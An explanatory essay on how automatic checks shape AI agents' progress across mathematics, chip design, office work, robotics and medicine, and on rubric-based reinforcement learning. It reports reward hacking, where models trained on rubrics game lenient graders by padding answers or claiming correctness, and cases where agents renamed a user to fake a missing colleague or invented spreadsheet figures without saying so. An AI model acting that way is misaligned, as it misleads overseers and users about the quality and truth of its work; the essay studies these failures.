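How easily a mathematical result can be checked depends on its form. If the answer is a number or a formula, a program can often test it directly. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians have to check ordinary written proofs by reading them.

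Two results from 2026 show the difference. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve but doesn't cast doubt on the proof.

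If a program can check the answers, researchers can set problems that nobody can yet solve. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can evaluate.

Models may also help to check written proofs. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark, had three models judge the steps of their own proofs and compared their verdicts with those of nine mathematicians. The models' verdicts were right more often than their steps were. A checker that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the steps, so the models evidently caught some errors. However, the comparison does not show that they could have replaced the mathematicians.

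AI may even be improving faster at mathematics than at software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared successive generations of models on six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six, but the gains were largest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on hacking contests, in which the system has to find a hidden piece of text. A program can check the answers to both immediately. The gains were smaller on the two benchmarks of programming and command-line work.

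The evidence from mathematics fits the argument from automatic checks. It also shows that ability alone does not lead to much use, since few people work as mathematicians. But it does not separate the effect of automatic checks from the effect of company effort, because AI companies chose mathematics as a target. Amodei said that reinforcement learning started with mathematics competitions, and running 10,000 agents on a single problem is a large investment.

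### Hardware design

Chip designers also write code. They use languages such as Verilog to describe what a circuit should store and compute, and a simulator shows how it would behave. A testbench, the equivalent of a software test, feeds signals into the simulated circuit and compares the output with the expected output. Other software then turns the description into a network of logic gates. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) uses 202 design tasks with testbenches, and 195 of the reference solutions passed both simulation and conversion into gates.

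Chip designers can go further than testing. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses equivalence checking, which proves or disproves that a new design behaves exactly like a reference design. Few software projects have such a strict check.

Hardware lacks a large public record because companies have good reason to keep chip designs secret. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) lists between 45 and 156 designs for each of four popular benchmarks, counting only the relevant part of one. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) offers more than 10,000 verified designs, an unprecedented number for hardware. Microsoft AI built about 26 times that many exercises from public software projects.

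The results are mixed. By 2025, models had high pass rates on the older benchmarks, which were mostly small problems from public repositories. For *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), experts wrote 783 new problems, and leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 solved no more than 34% of those that required writing code. In March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* still described frontier models' scores on these problems as relatively low, and in June *RTL-BenchLS* found substantial room for improvement on its own tasks.

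A dependence on public examples would explain the contrast between old and new problems, which resembles models' trouble with new programming languages such as Gleam. But the new problems were also harder, which could explain the contrast too. The 34% figure doesn't show that hardware lags behind software, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets of tasks. AI companies may also have put less effort into chip design because it has fewer customers. A developer could test this by training a model on the 10,000 designs, using the simulator to provide the reward. A large gain would suggest that models had mainly lacked hardware exercises to train on.

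### A simulated company

Routine office work is easy for people, but there are few good public records of it. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared it with software work by building an imitation software company. The company had websites for code, documents, project plans and chat, and simulated colleagues whom the agent could message. The researchers wrote 175 tasks and programs to check each stage of them, and a language model judged some of the less structured results. The paper's newest results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

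| Type of task | Number of tasks | Completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 (38%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| Administration | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) |

The administrative and financial tasks included filling in spreadsheets, collecting information from several people and reading scanned documents. Xu and colleagues consider these conceptually easier for people than software engineering. They suggest that agents did worse on them because AI developers had concentrated on coding, partly to do well on famous benchmarks, and because companies keep administrative and financial data private.

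That explanation does not fit the whole table. Project management and human resources also leave little public record, yet the agent did about as well on them as on software. Data science scored near the bottom, even though it is close to programming. The numbers are also so small that one more success would have doubled the finance score. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticises the benchmark for covering finance only superficially.

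The programs the agent had to use also seem to have mattered. It completed 41% of tasks involving the project-planning site and 34% of those involving the code site, but only 13% of those involving ownCloud, an online office suite. The agent software sometimes got stuck because it could not close ownCloud's welcome message. In another case, an agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user to match that colleague's name.

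Agents have since become much better at operating office software, so these scores are out of date. By 2026, most of the models that Bechard and colleagues tested did about as well through a browser as through a command line. If the interface was the main obstacle, a new comparison should show finance and administration catching up with software engineering. If they still lagged, the lack of public records or of company effort would better explain the gap.

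Because the record was missing, twenty people had to spend about 3,000 hours building the benchmark, or around 17 hours per task. Part of this work can now be automated. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent works out which parts of a desktop program's internal state it can inspect, then writes and tests the software that checks whether a task succeeded.

### Task lengths in different fields

In July 2025, METR extended its time horizon beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks took people and find published scores for many models. It assumed that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

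odds of success = e^(β × log₂(horizon / task length))

The slope β describes how strongly success depends on task length. With METR's usual value of 0.6, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at 50% of 100-minute tasks, about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed this slope and looked for the horizon that would produce the score. METR used a different method for self-driving and corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

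| Field | Horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use, on the desktop or the web | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None calculated |

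Software was therefore in the same group as mathematics and science questions, not far ahead of every other field. A program can check the answers in all three. But a program also checks the results in the two computer-use benchmarks, where the horizons were far shorter, so an automatic check cannot have been enough by itself. Most failures in one of those benchmarks involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that the environment was part of the problem.

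METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. Closing a fiftyfold gap takes between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at one doubling every four months. Later results roughly match this estimate. In 2025, according to Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi*, the best systems completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's short tasks. During 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed a similar share of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which typically take a person 1.6 hours. So in less than two years, agents came close to handling computer-use tasks as long as the software tasks they could handle in early 2025.

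METR has continued to update its software horizons, but its main page still refers to the 2025 study for other fields. That study's estimates are noisy, and many of its benchmarks had no measured human times. METR also warns that benchmarks favour tasks that are cheap to run and score, and that developers can easily train on such tasks. The study's benchmarks almost entirely left out management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid jobs in the United States.

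### Robots

Robots have much less of what helped coding agents. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) names four conditions behind the success of digital agents: an interface in the model's own format, results that a program can verify, abundant data, and environments that are easy to copy and reset. It argues that agents are less capable where these conditions are weaker, and that all four are weaker in the physical world. To build one well-known robot dataset, for example, 50 people spent a year recording about 350 hours of robots at work.

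Comparing two robot skills, walking and handling cloth, is more informative than comparing robots with software, because neither skill has a public record like GitHub's. A four-legged robot can learn to walk on uneven ground in about 20 minutes when thousands of simulated robots practise in parallel. Simulators represent rigid bodies well but have only begun to cover complex materials such as cloth and liquids, and skills learned in a poor simulation often fail on a real robot. The difference between the two skills therefore seems to come from the practice environment, although walking may also be easier to score.

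General models have recently begun to get around some of these limits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained robot software on many benchmarks without any training for those tasks, so a field can benefit from abilities that a model learned elsewhere. But many of the tests pause the simulated world while the model computes, and the real world can't be paused. On one benchmark, a model spent an average of 55 minutes computing per task, for tasks with between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement.

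### Is the gap growing?

If automatic checks drive progress, the gap between agents' performance on work that has such checks and on work that lacks them should keep widening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes an experiment by a team including Kapoor and Narayanan.

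The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them, and the original researchers reviewed the results. The agents managed the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. Reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. In both cases, the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing course, and they left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

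AI research has most of software engineering's other advantages. The work is largely digital, AI companies badly want to automate it, and the researchers are among the keenest users of agents. But it lacks a quick way to tell whether an idea is good. Agents have succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research, which is good evidence that such checks matter and that a company's need for automation is not enough.

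However, two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges these problems and also notes that its members are known for their position on the subject. An experiment at one point in time also cannot show that a gap is growing, which would require giving older and newer models the same open-ended tasks.

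*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the claim. In the study, 41 models attempted examples of more than 6,000 work tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with relevant experience rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Models reached that standard in 60% of more than 60,000 ratings. The rate was 64% for office and administrative support, 56% for computing and mathematics, and 50% for law. Software had no lead, although computing tasks were longer on average, which probably explains part of their lower score.

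Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in nearly every group of occupations. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Success also depended much less on task length than in METR's work, falling by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task was ten times longer.

These were written answers of at most 700 words, though, not agents' work, and each task came with all the information the model needed. A person reading such an answer may also overlook a mistake that a test would catch. The study suggests that models had improved at writing for most professions by 2025, and that software's lead appears mainly when an agent has to act over many steps. It cannot rule out a gap that opened in 2026.

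Another objection is that people may fail to notice progress on open-ended work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, describes asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs debate what an image shows. Judged as a whole, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. But the post also lists 14 requirements, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later failures were caused by details such as a missing minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate instead of compete.

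The post makes a good case against judging work only as a success or failure, but it concerns a single task whose correct result was already known. Nobody can write such a list for an unanswered research question. The two rejected papers may have been much better than anything an agent could have written a year earlier, or no better.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose agents have a horizon of 100 minutes in one field and 2 minutes in another, and both horizons double five times over the same period. They become about 53 hours and 64 minutes. The first is still 50 times as long as the second, and the second field is still the same number of months behind. But the difference between the horizons has grown from 98 minutes to about 52 hours, so someone who looks at finished work would see a widening gap even though both fields are improving at the same rate.

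Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that a gap exists between verifiable and open-ended work, but they have not shown that it is growing. Benchmarks are unlikely to settle the question. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues that any task precise enough to become a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. Repeating the experiment with new models and more papers, as Kapoor's team plans to do, would provide better evidence.

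### Ability, use and autonomy

In these comparisons, automatic checks best explain what agents can do. Agents are strong in mathematics, which has good checks, and weak in open-ended AI research, which lacks them but has almost all the other proposed advantages. But checks are not enough when an agent struggles to operate its environment, as in computer use, and hardware design suggests that public examples matter too. Early adoption explains little of agents' ability, since AI researchers use agents constantly and still cannot hand over the open-ended part of their work.

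That heavy use shows why ability and use need separate explanations, since an agent that cannot choose a good research question can still save a researcher hours of programming. People use agents most when they have a lot of work that agents can do well enough and are willing to try them, so early adoption and companies' own needs remain plausible explanations of use. Evidence about use in other fields is thin because most of these studies measured what models could do, not whether people chose to use them.

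How much autonomy agents get seems to depend more on the consequences of a mistake than on their ability. OpenAI could run thousands of agents on a mathematics problem because a failed proof wastes only computing power, but in one protocol for testing robots, an operator has to stand at the emergency stop for the entire trial. Customer-service agents handled small, standard requests on their own early on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes software as unusual because an agent's actions can have important effects and still be easy to inspect. This is largely because of sandboxes and version control, which supports the view that the software environment, together with tests, explains why agents could work autonomously.

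The comparisons don show how much of the difference between fields comes from good checks and how much from company effort, because AI companies have trained their models heavily in the fields that are easiest to check. Hardware design may offer the best chance to separate the two. It already has simulators and strict checks, so if a company made a serious effort there and agents still lagged, the most likely cause would be the shortage of public designs.

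## Whether work outside software can be graded automatically

Programmers and chip designers already had automatic checks when AI developers began to train agents. Most other professions did not, but AI developers may be able to build checks for them. The three main methods are to compare a result with a known answer, to inspect the final state of a simulated workplace, and to have a model grade the work by a rubric. Developers use all three mainly in training, so a professional who uses the finished agent may still have to judge its work herself.

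### Known answers and simulated workplaces

To grade by known answers, a developer needs questions that people have already answered correctly. She hides the answers from the model, has it attempt each question several times, and rewards the attempts that match. If an accountant has worked out the tax due on a set of invoices, a program can compare the model's figure with the accountant's. When a correct answer can take several forms, such as two names for the same disease, another model can check whether an attempt matches.

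Grading against an answer key works best for questions with only one answer. Wei gives naming a Dutch footballer as an example of a question with many. A list of famous players would settle many answers quickly, but someone would have to look up an obscure one. A lawyer looking for a case that supports her argument may have dozens of good options, and an answer key is unlikely to contain them all. A matching answer can also hide bad work. If a model processing invoices makes two mistakes that cancel out, it still gets the full reward.

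A simulated workplace suits tasks in which an agent has to change something. Suppose the online shop owes a customer 4.90 euros for a delivery charge it should have waived. The developer fills an imitation payment system with customers and orders and tells the agent to correct the mistake. When the agent stops, a program checks that the customer has received exactly one refund of 4.90 euros, that the order shows the refund, and that nothing else has changed. The last check, which serves the same purpose as pass-to-pass tests in software, prevents an agent from passing by refunding every customer.

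The program can check only what the system records, so it can confirm that the agent sent an apology but not that the apology was tactful. It can also reject a correct solution, for example if the shop's policy allows a voucher instead of a refund but the program looks only for a refund.

### Grading legal advice by rubric

Developers grade advice, analysis and most writing with rubrics. For example, a tenant's lease lets her leave at the end of any month if she gives three full months' notice by registered letter, counted from the day she posts it. On 10 March she emails her landlord that she will leave at the end of June, and on 25 March she asks a lawyer whether everything is settled. It isn't, because she gave notice by email, but she can still leave at the end of June if she posts a registered letter by 31 March.

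Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion in a rubric one of four labels. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A model acting as judge reads the question, the answer and the criteria, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then calculates the score:

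score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The table applies these weights to a short answer and a long answer to the tenant's question.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the email does not count as notice | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to post a registered letter by 31 March | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids inventing rights that the lease does not give her | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
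| Quotes the notice clause | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests keeping proof of postage | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking the landlord to accept the email | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Score | 4.2 in total | 2.9/4.2 = 0.69 | 3.2/4.2 = 0.76 |

The long answer scores higher even though it tells her to send a registered letter without mentioning the deadline, which she most urgently needs to know. If she waits until April, she will owe another month's rent. Training on this rubric would push a model towards the long answer.

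A coding agent usually can't make up for a failed test in this way, because in the basic scheme an attempt that fails any test scores 0. The developer could give the deadline a much larger weight, but then someone would have to work out, for every question, which criterion an answer must meet.

### What an unreliable grader does to training

Even with a good rubric, the grader will make mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are good and 900 are bad. If the grader passes 90% of the good attempts and 10% of the bad ones, it passes 90 of each, so half of the rewarded attempts are bad.

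Passing bad attempts does more harm here than failing good ones. If the grader passed every good attempt but still passed 10% of the bad ones, 90 of 190 rewarded attempts would be bad, or 47%. If it instead passed 90% of the good attempts and only 1% of the bad ones, 9 of 99 would be bad, or 9%. A stronger model would also help. If half of its attempts were good, the original grader would pass 450 good ones and 50 bad ones, so only 10% of the rewarded attempts would be bad.

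A user who relied on the original grader would be wrong half the time, but the grader might still be useful for training. A good attempt is nine times as likely as a bad one to earn a reward, so training should favour good work if the grader's mistakes are random.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates random mistakes from systematic ones by treating a judge's score as a sum:

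score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random, while bias consistently favors something other than quality, such as length, flattery or a statement that the answer is correct.

The same error rates can do much more harm if they come from bias. Suppose the 90 bad attempts that pass all use one trick, which the grader always accepts, while it rejects the other 810 bad attempts. The grader still passes 10% of bad attempts. But a model that always used the trick would score 100%, while a model that did only good work would score 90%, so training would favour the trick.

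### An experiment in which rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, tested whether training with rubrics works better than training with a judge model's unaided marks. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions or about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. The model in training made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In the baseline runs, it gave each attempt a mark from 1 to 10 without the rubric.

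The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In this method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of marking each criterion separately. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

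A smaller experiment compared several training methods on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested the results on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
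| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between unaided marks and the best rubric method. This fits Kim's argument that model judges should have the same extra information that people use when they grade. The results also suggest that experts may not have to write every rubric, because a model can turn their answers to the questions into criteria that work about as well.

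GPT-4o-mini graded the attempts in training and also judged the main HealthBench results. A model that had learned to exploit patterns in GPT-4o-mini's grading could therefore have scored well without giving better medical advice. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its questions are multiple-choice and have an answer key.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their team, also at Scale AI, included Gunjal. They trained a similar model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the grading.

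Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria the grader had newly credited. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the new credits at first and 65% by the end (weighted by each criterion's importance). The grader had stayed the same, but training had increasingly rewarded answers that benefited from its mistakes. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the tenant's case, a lenient grader might credit the long answer for telling her to send a registered letter, even though the criterion also requires the deadline.

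With the stronger grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong new credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise. But the answers still got worse in important ways. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

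Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer included. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't easily list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

The judges in this experiment were also models. They agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but experts might not share the models' overall preferences. The researchers also ran each version of the training only once.

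*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in a newer model with 4 billion parameters. Training raised its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had written and the training had not used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers in both cases. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

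To find out what the rubric rewarded, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could gain by doing both. Recommending a needless test raised the reward by 0.3.

Length alone did not explain the loss, since shortening the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria about the same. But when the researchers grouped the criteria so that an answer earned points only for meeting every criterion in a group, the model recovered about a third of the loss. In the tenant's case, the first three criteria could form a group on her legal position, worth 2.9 points, and the rest could form one on practical help, worth 1.3. The short answer would still score 2.9/4.2, or 0.69, but the long one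 would fall to 1.3/4.2, or 0.31.

The full version of this remedy also cancels a group's points if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the detailed rubric score to 35.0 and the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. When the model was instead trained to imitate good answers to the same kind of questions, without reinforcement learning, it scored higher on the doctors' criteria than it had before training, so bad training questions don't fully explain the problem.

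Results differed by field. When a model was trained on writing tasks, two judges from different companies almost never preferred the original model to the trained one, even without a rubric. When a model was trained on science questions, one judge preferred the original in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%, so a researcher using only one of them could report either a great success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

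*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder form of reward hacking, in which answers gained credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. Scores fell when the researchers had a model regrade these answers with instructions not to reward the claims alone. At one point in training, for 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers received full marks. On those questions, the rubric could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones, just as tests can't when every attempt passes.

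### Diagnosis and the rest of medicine

Some medical work cannot be graded quickly, but diagnosis is among the easier parts to grade because doctors can often establish later what was wrong with a patient. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

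*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, describes the simulation. Each of the 304 hard cases begins with a few sentences about the patient. The system or doctor can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the information requested. If someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, this model invents a result consistent with the rest of the file. Doctors reviewed 508 of the model's responses and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

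Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, using a five-point scale that doctors wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's own doctors checked 112 of these judgements and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. This grading was much easier than grading open-ended advice, because the model was given the correct answer.

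The simulation also estimates the cost of the tests, because a system could otherwise improve its chances by ordering every available test. In the 2026 results, a version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems.

The grading leaves out much of what doctors do. All the hard cases involve sick people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. They did not grade the pain, risk or delay that a test might cause. The system received the findings of physical examinations as text, so it did not have to notice a swelling or calm a frightened patient. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas in a hospital they could consult specialists. A correct diagnosis does not guarantee that the patient gets the right treatment or recovers.

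Other parts of medicine need different checks, and each check has its own gaps.

| Part of the work | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a disease | Comparison with the established diagnosis | False alarms in healthy people |
| Renewing a prescription | Inspection of the final record | Whether the patient should still take the drug |
| Advising a worried parent | Rubric written by doctors | Whether the parent understands the advice and acts on it |
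| Choosing a treatment | The patient's later health | What would have happened with another treatment |

Microsoft's study also tested a system without training it. The system, MAI-DxO, organises existing models into a simulated panel of doctors. A developer could use the study's diagnostic simulation to reward a model during training, but would need many more cases and would have to watch for the model exploiting the invented test results.

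Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. Agreement with doctors would not show that the system improves patients' health.

### Can better rubrics and judges close the gap?

Optimists can argue that these failures come from early versions of a new method. Experts can write criteria that penalise mistakes as well as reward useful content, and the models used as judges are improving. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Some loss remained, but a developer in late 2026 can use much better judges than either of the graders they tested.

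Researchers are also trying to improve the rubrics, much as developers had to repair software tests. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair flaws in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that a model can't rely on the same list every time.

Training on graded tasks may also improve a model at other tasks. The gain on GPQA-Diamond suggests some transfer, since the model had trained on written answers and the test used multiple choice. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which training on a mixture of known answers and rubrics did better than training on either alone. If such gains extend to whole professions, developers could train a model on the parts of law or medicine that are easy to grade and expect it to improve at the rest.

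Sceptics can reply that better judges do not help when the evidence they need does not exist yet. A contract clause may matter only if the parties have a dispute years later. In finance, luck adds to the delay. Suppose a fund manager's choices beat the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, but luck typically moves the yearly result by 15 points up or down. Over *n* years, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to 15/√*n*, so it would take 225 years to reduce it to one point, half the manager's advantage. A developer could use past prices instead of waiting, but a model may have learned from its training text which companies did well.

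Experts also disagree about what good work is. If 60% of surgeons would operate on a frail patient and 40% would not, a rubric based on the majority would reward recommending the operation every time, although the right choice may depend on what the patient wants. A rubric could reward discussing both options instead, but then a model might learn to avoid recommending either, even when one is clearly better.

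Disagreement among experts is the weakest of the sceptics' objections, because software has the same problem. Maintainers in METR's study often rejected fixes that their own projects had once merged, yet tests were still useful for training. AI developers could train models for other fields on the points that nearly all experts agree on. Slow outcomes are a more serious obstacle for work such as investing or choosing a treatment, where the result matters more than how sensible the advice sounds.

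The evidence that models exploit rubrics is strong for medical advice, but nearly all of it comes from small models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a small model may collect easy points because it can't yet meet the hard criteria. For example, a reminder to drink enough water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care. A more capable model might earn points for both. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the one with 7 billion, so greater size alone may not help.

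An experiment could settle much of the dispute. A developer would train a leading model on rubrics in one field, such as contract law, and save a copy at regular intervals. Practising lawyers who had not written the rubrics would then compare each copy's work with the original model's, without knowing which model had produced which answer. They would look for serious mistakes and say which answer they preferred. Some of the tasks should be of a kind that the training did not include.

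The optimists would be right about contract law if the lawyers' verdicts kept improving along with the rubric score, including on the unfamiliar tasks. If the score kept rising while the lawyers saw no improvement or found more mistakes, the sceptics would be right, at least about that method of grading. For treatment decisions, the developer would also have to follow patients for months or years, because even a unanimous panel of doctors can be wrong about what will help.

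## Whether coding agents can do other office work

AI companies might use their agents' programming skill for other office work instead of building tests, sandboxes and training tasks for every profession. Much office work consists of reading files and producing new ones, and a program can do both. An agent that can program could therefore calculate a budget, sort a thousand contracts or lay out a slide deck by writing code, even if its developer never trained it in accounting, law or design. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) makes a version of this claim, describing Codex as no longer just a coding tool and listing reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts among the things knowledge workers mainly create with it.

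### Two spreadsheets and a report

Suppose the online shop's accountant has to explain why May's orders don't match the payments. The shop's list shows 4,000 orders worth 200,000 euros, but the payment company's list shows only 196,900 euros. She gives both files to a coding agent and asks it to explain the 3,100-euro difference and draft a one-page report for the owner.

The agent writes a short program that matches the two lists by order number. It finds 2,000 euros in payments made late in the day on 31 May, which the payment company counted under June, and 900 euros in cancelled orders. The last 200 euros are for four orders that the shop shipped although nobody had paid for them.

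| Step | What a program can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Put both files into the same format | No rows or euros have disappeared | Whether the accountant exported the right files |
| Match orders with payments | No payment appears twice | Whether a customer entered the wrong order number |
| Explain the gap | The explanations add up to 3,100 euros | Whether the explanations are true |
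| Draft the report | Every figure agrees with the spreadsheet | Whether the report tells the owner what she needs to know |

An agent that could not explain the last 200 euros might label them "rounding differences", and the totals would still balance. The accountant would notice only if she looked into the amount herself.

The work on the files has several of software's advantages. The agent can experiment on copies, and because it works in code, it does not matter much that few companies publish their accounts for an agent to learn from. These advantages do not extend to work outside the files. To find out why four unpaid parcels left the warehouse, someone has to ask the people who work there.

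### How agents and people did the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of how agents and people do such work. The researchers hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks, 48 people in all, and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands. The tasks ranged from checking attendance records to designing a logo. The freelancers could use any software, including AI. A recording tool saved their clicks, keystrokes and screens, and a language model grouped these into larger steps that could be compared with the agents' steps.

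Agents and people shared 83% of the steps and nearly always took them in the same order. But people used programs such as Excel and PowerPoint, while the agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and graphic design. This is consistent with the claim that agents do other office work by writing code.

However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying they were invented. Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had been given and searched the web for other copies. That may have been harmless because the reports were public, but the shop's payment file has no copy online. Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages such behaviour when it rewards an agent merely for producing a result.

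They suggest dividing work by how easy it is to program. A fixed program can clean up a spreadsheet reliably, so an agent should do it. Reading scanned bills depends on vision, and no fixed program is certain to get it right. Drawing a logo falls in between, because an agent can do it with code, but designers' tools offer no direct way to do so.

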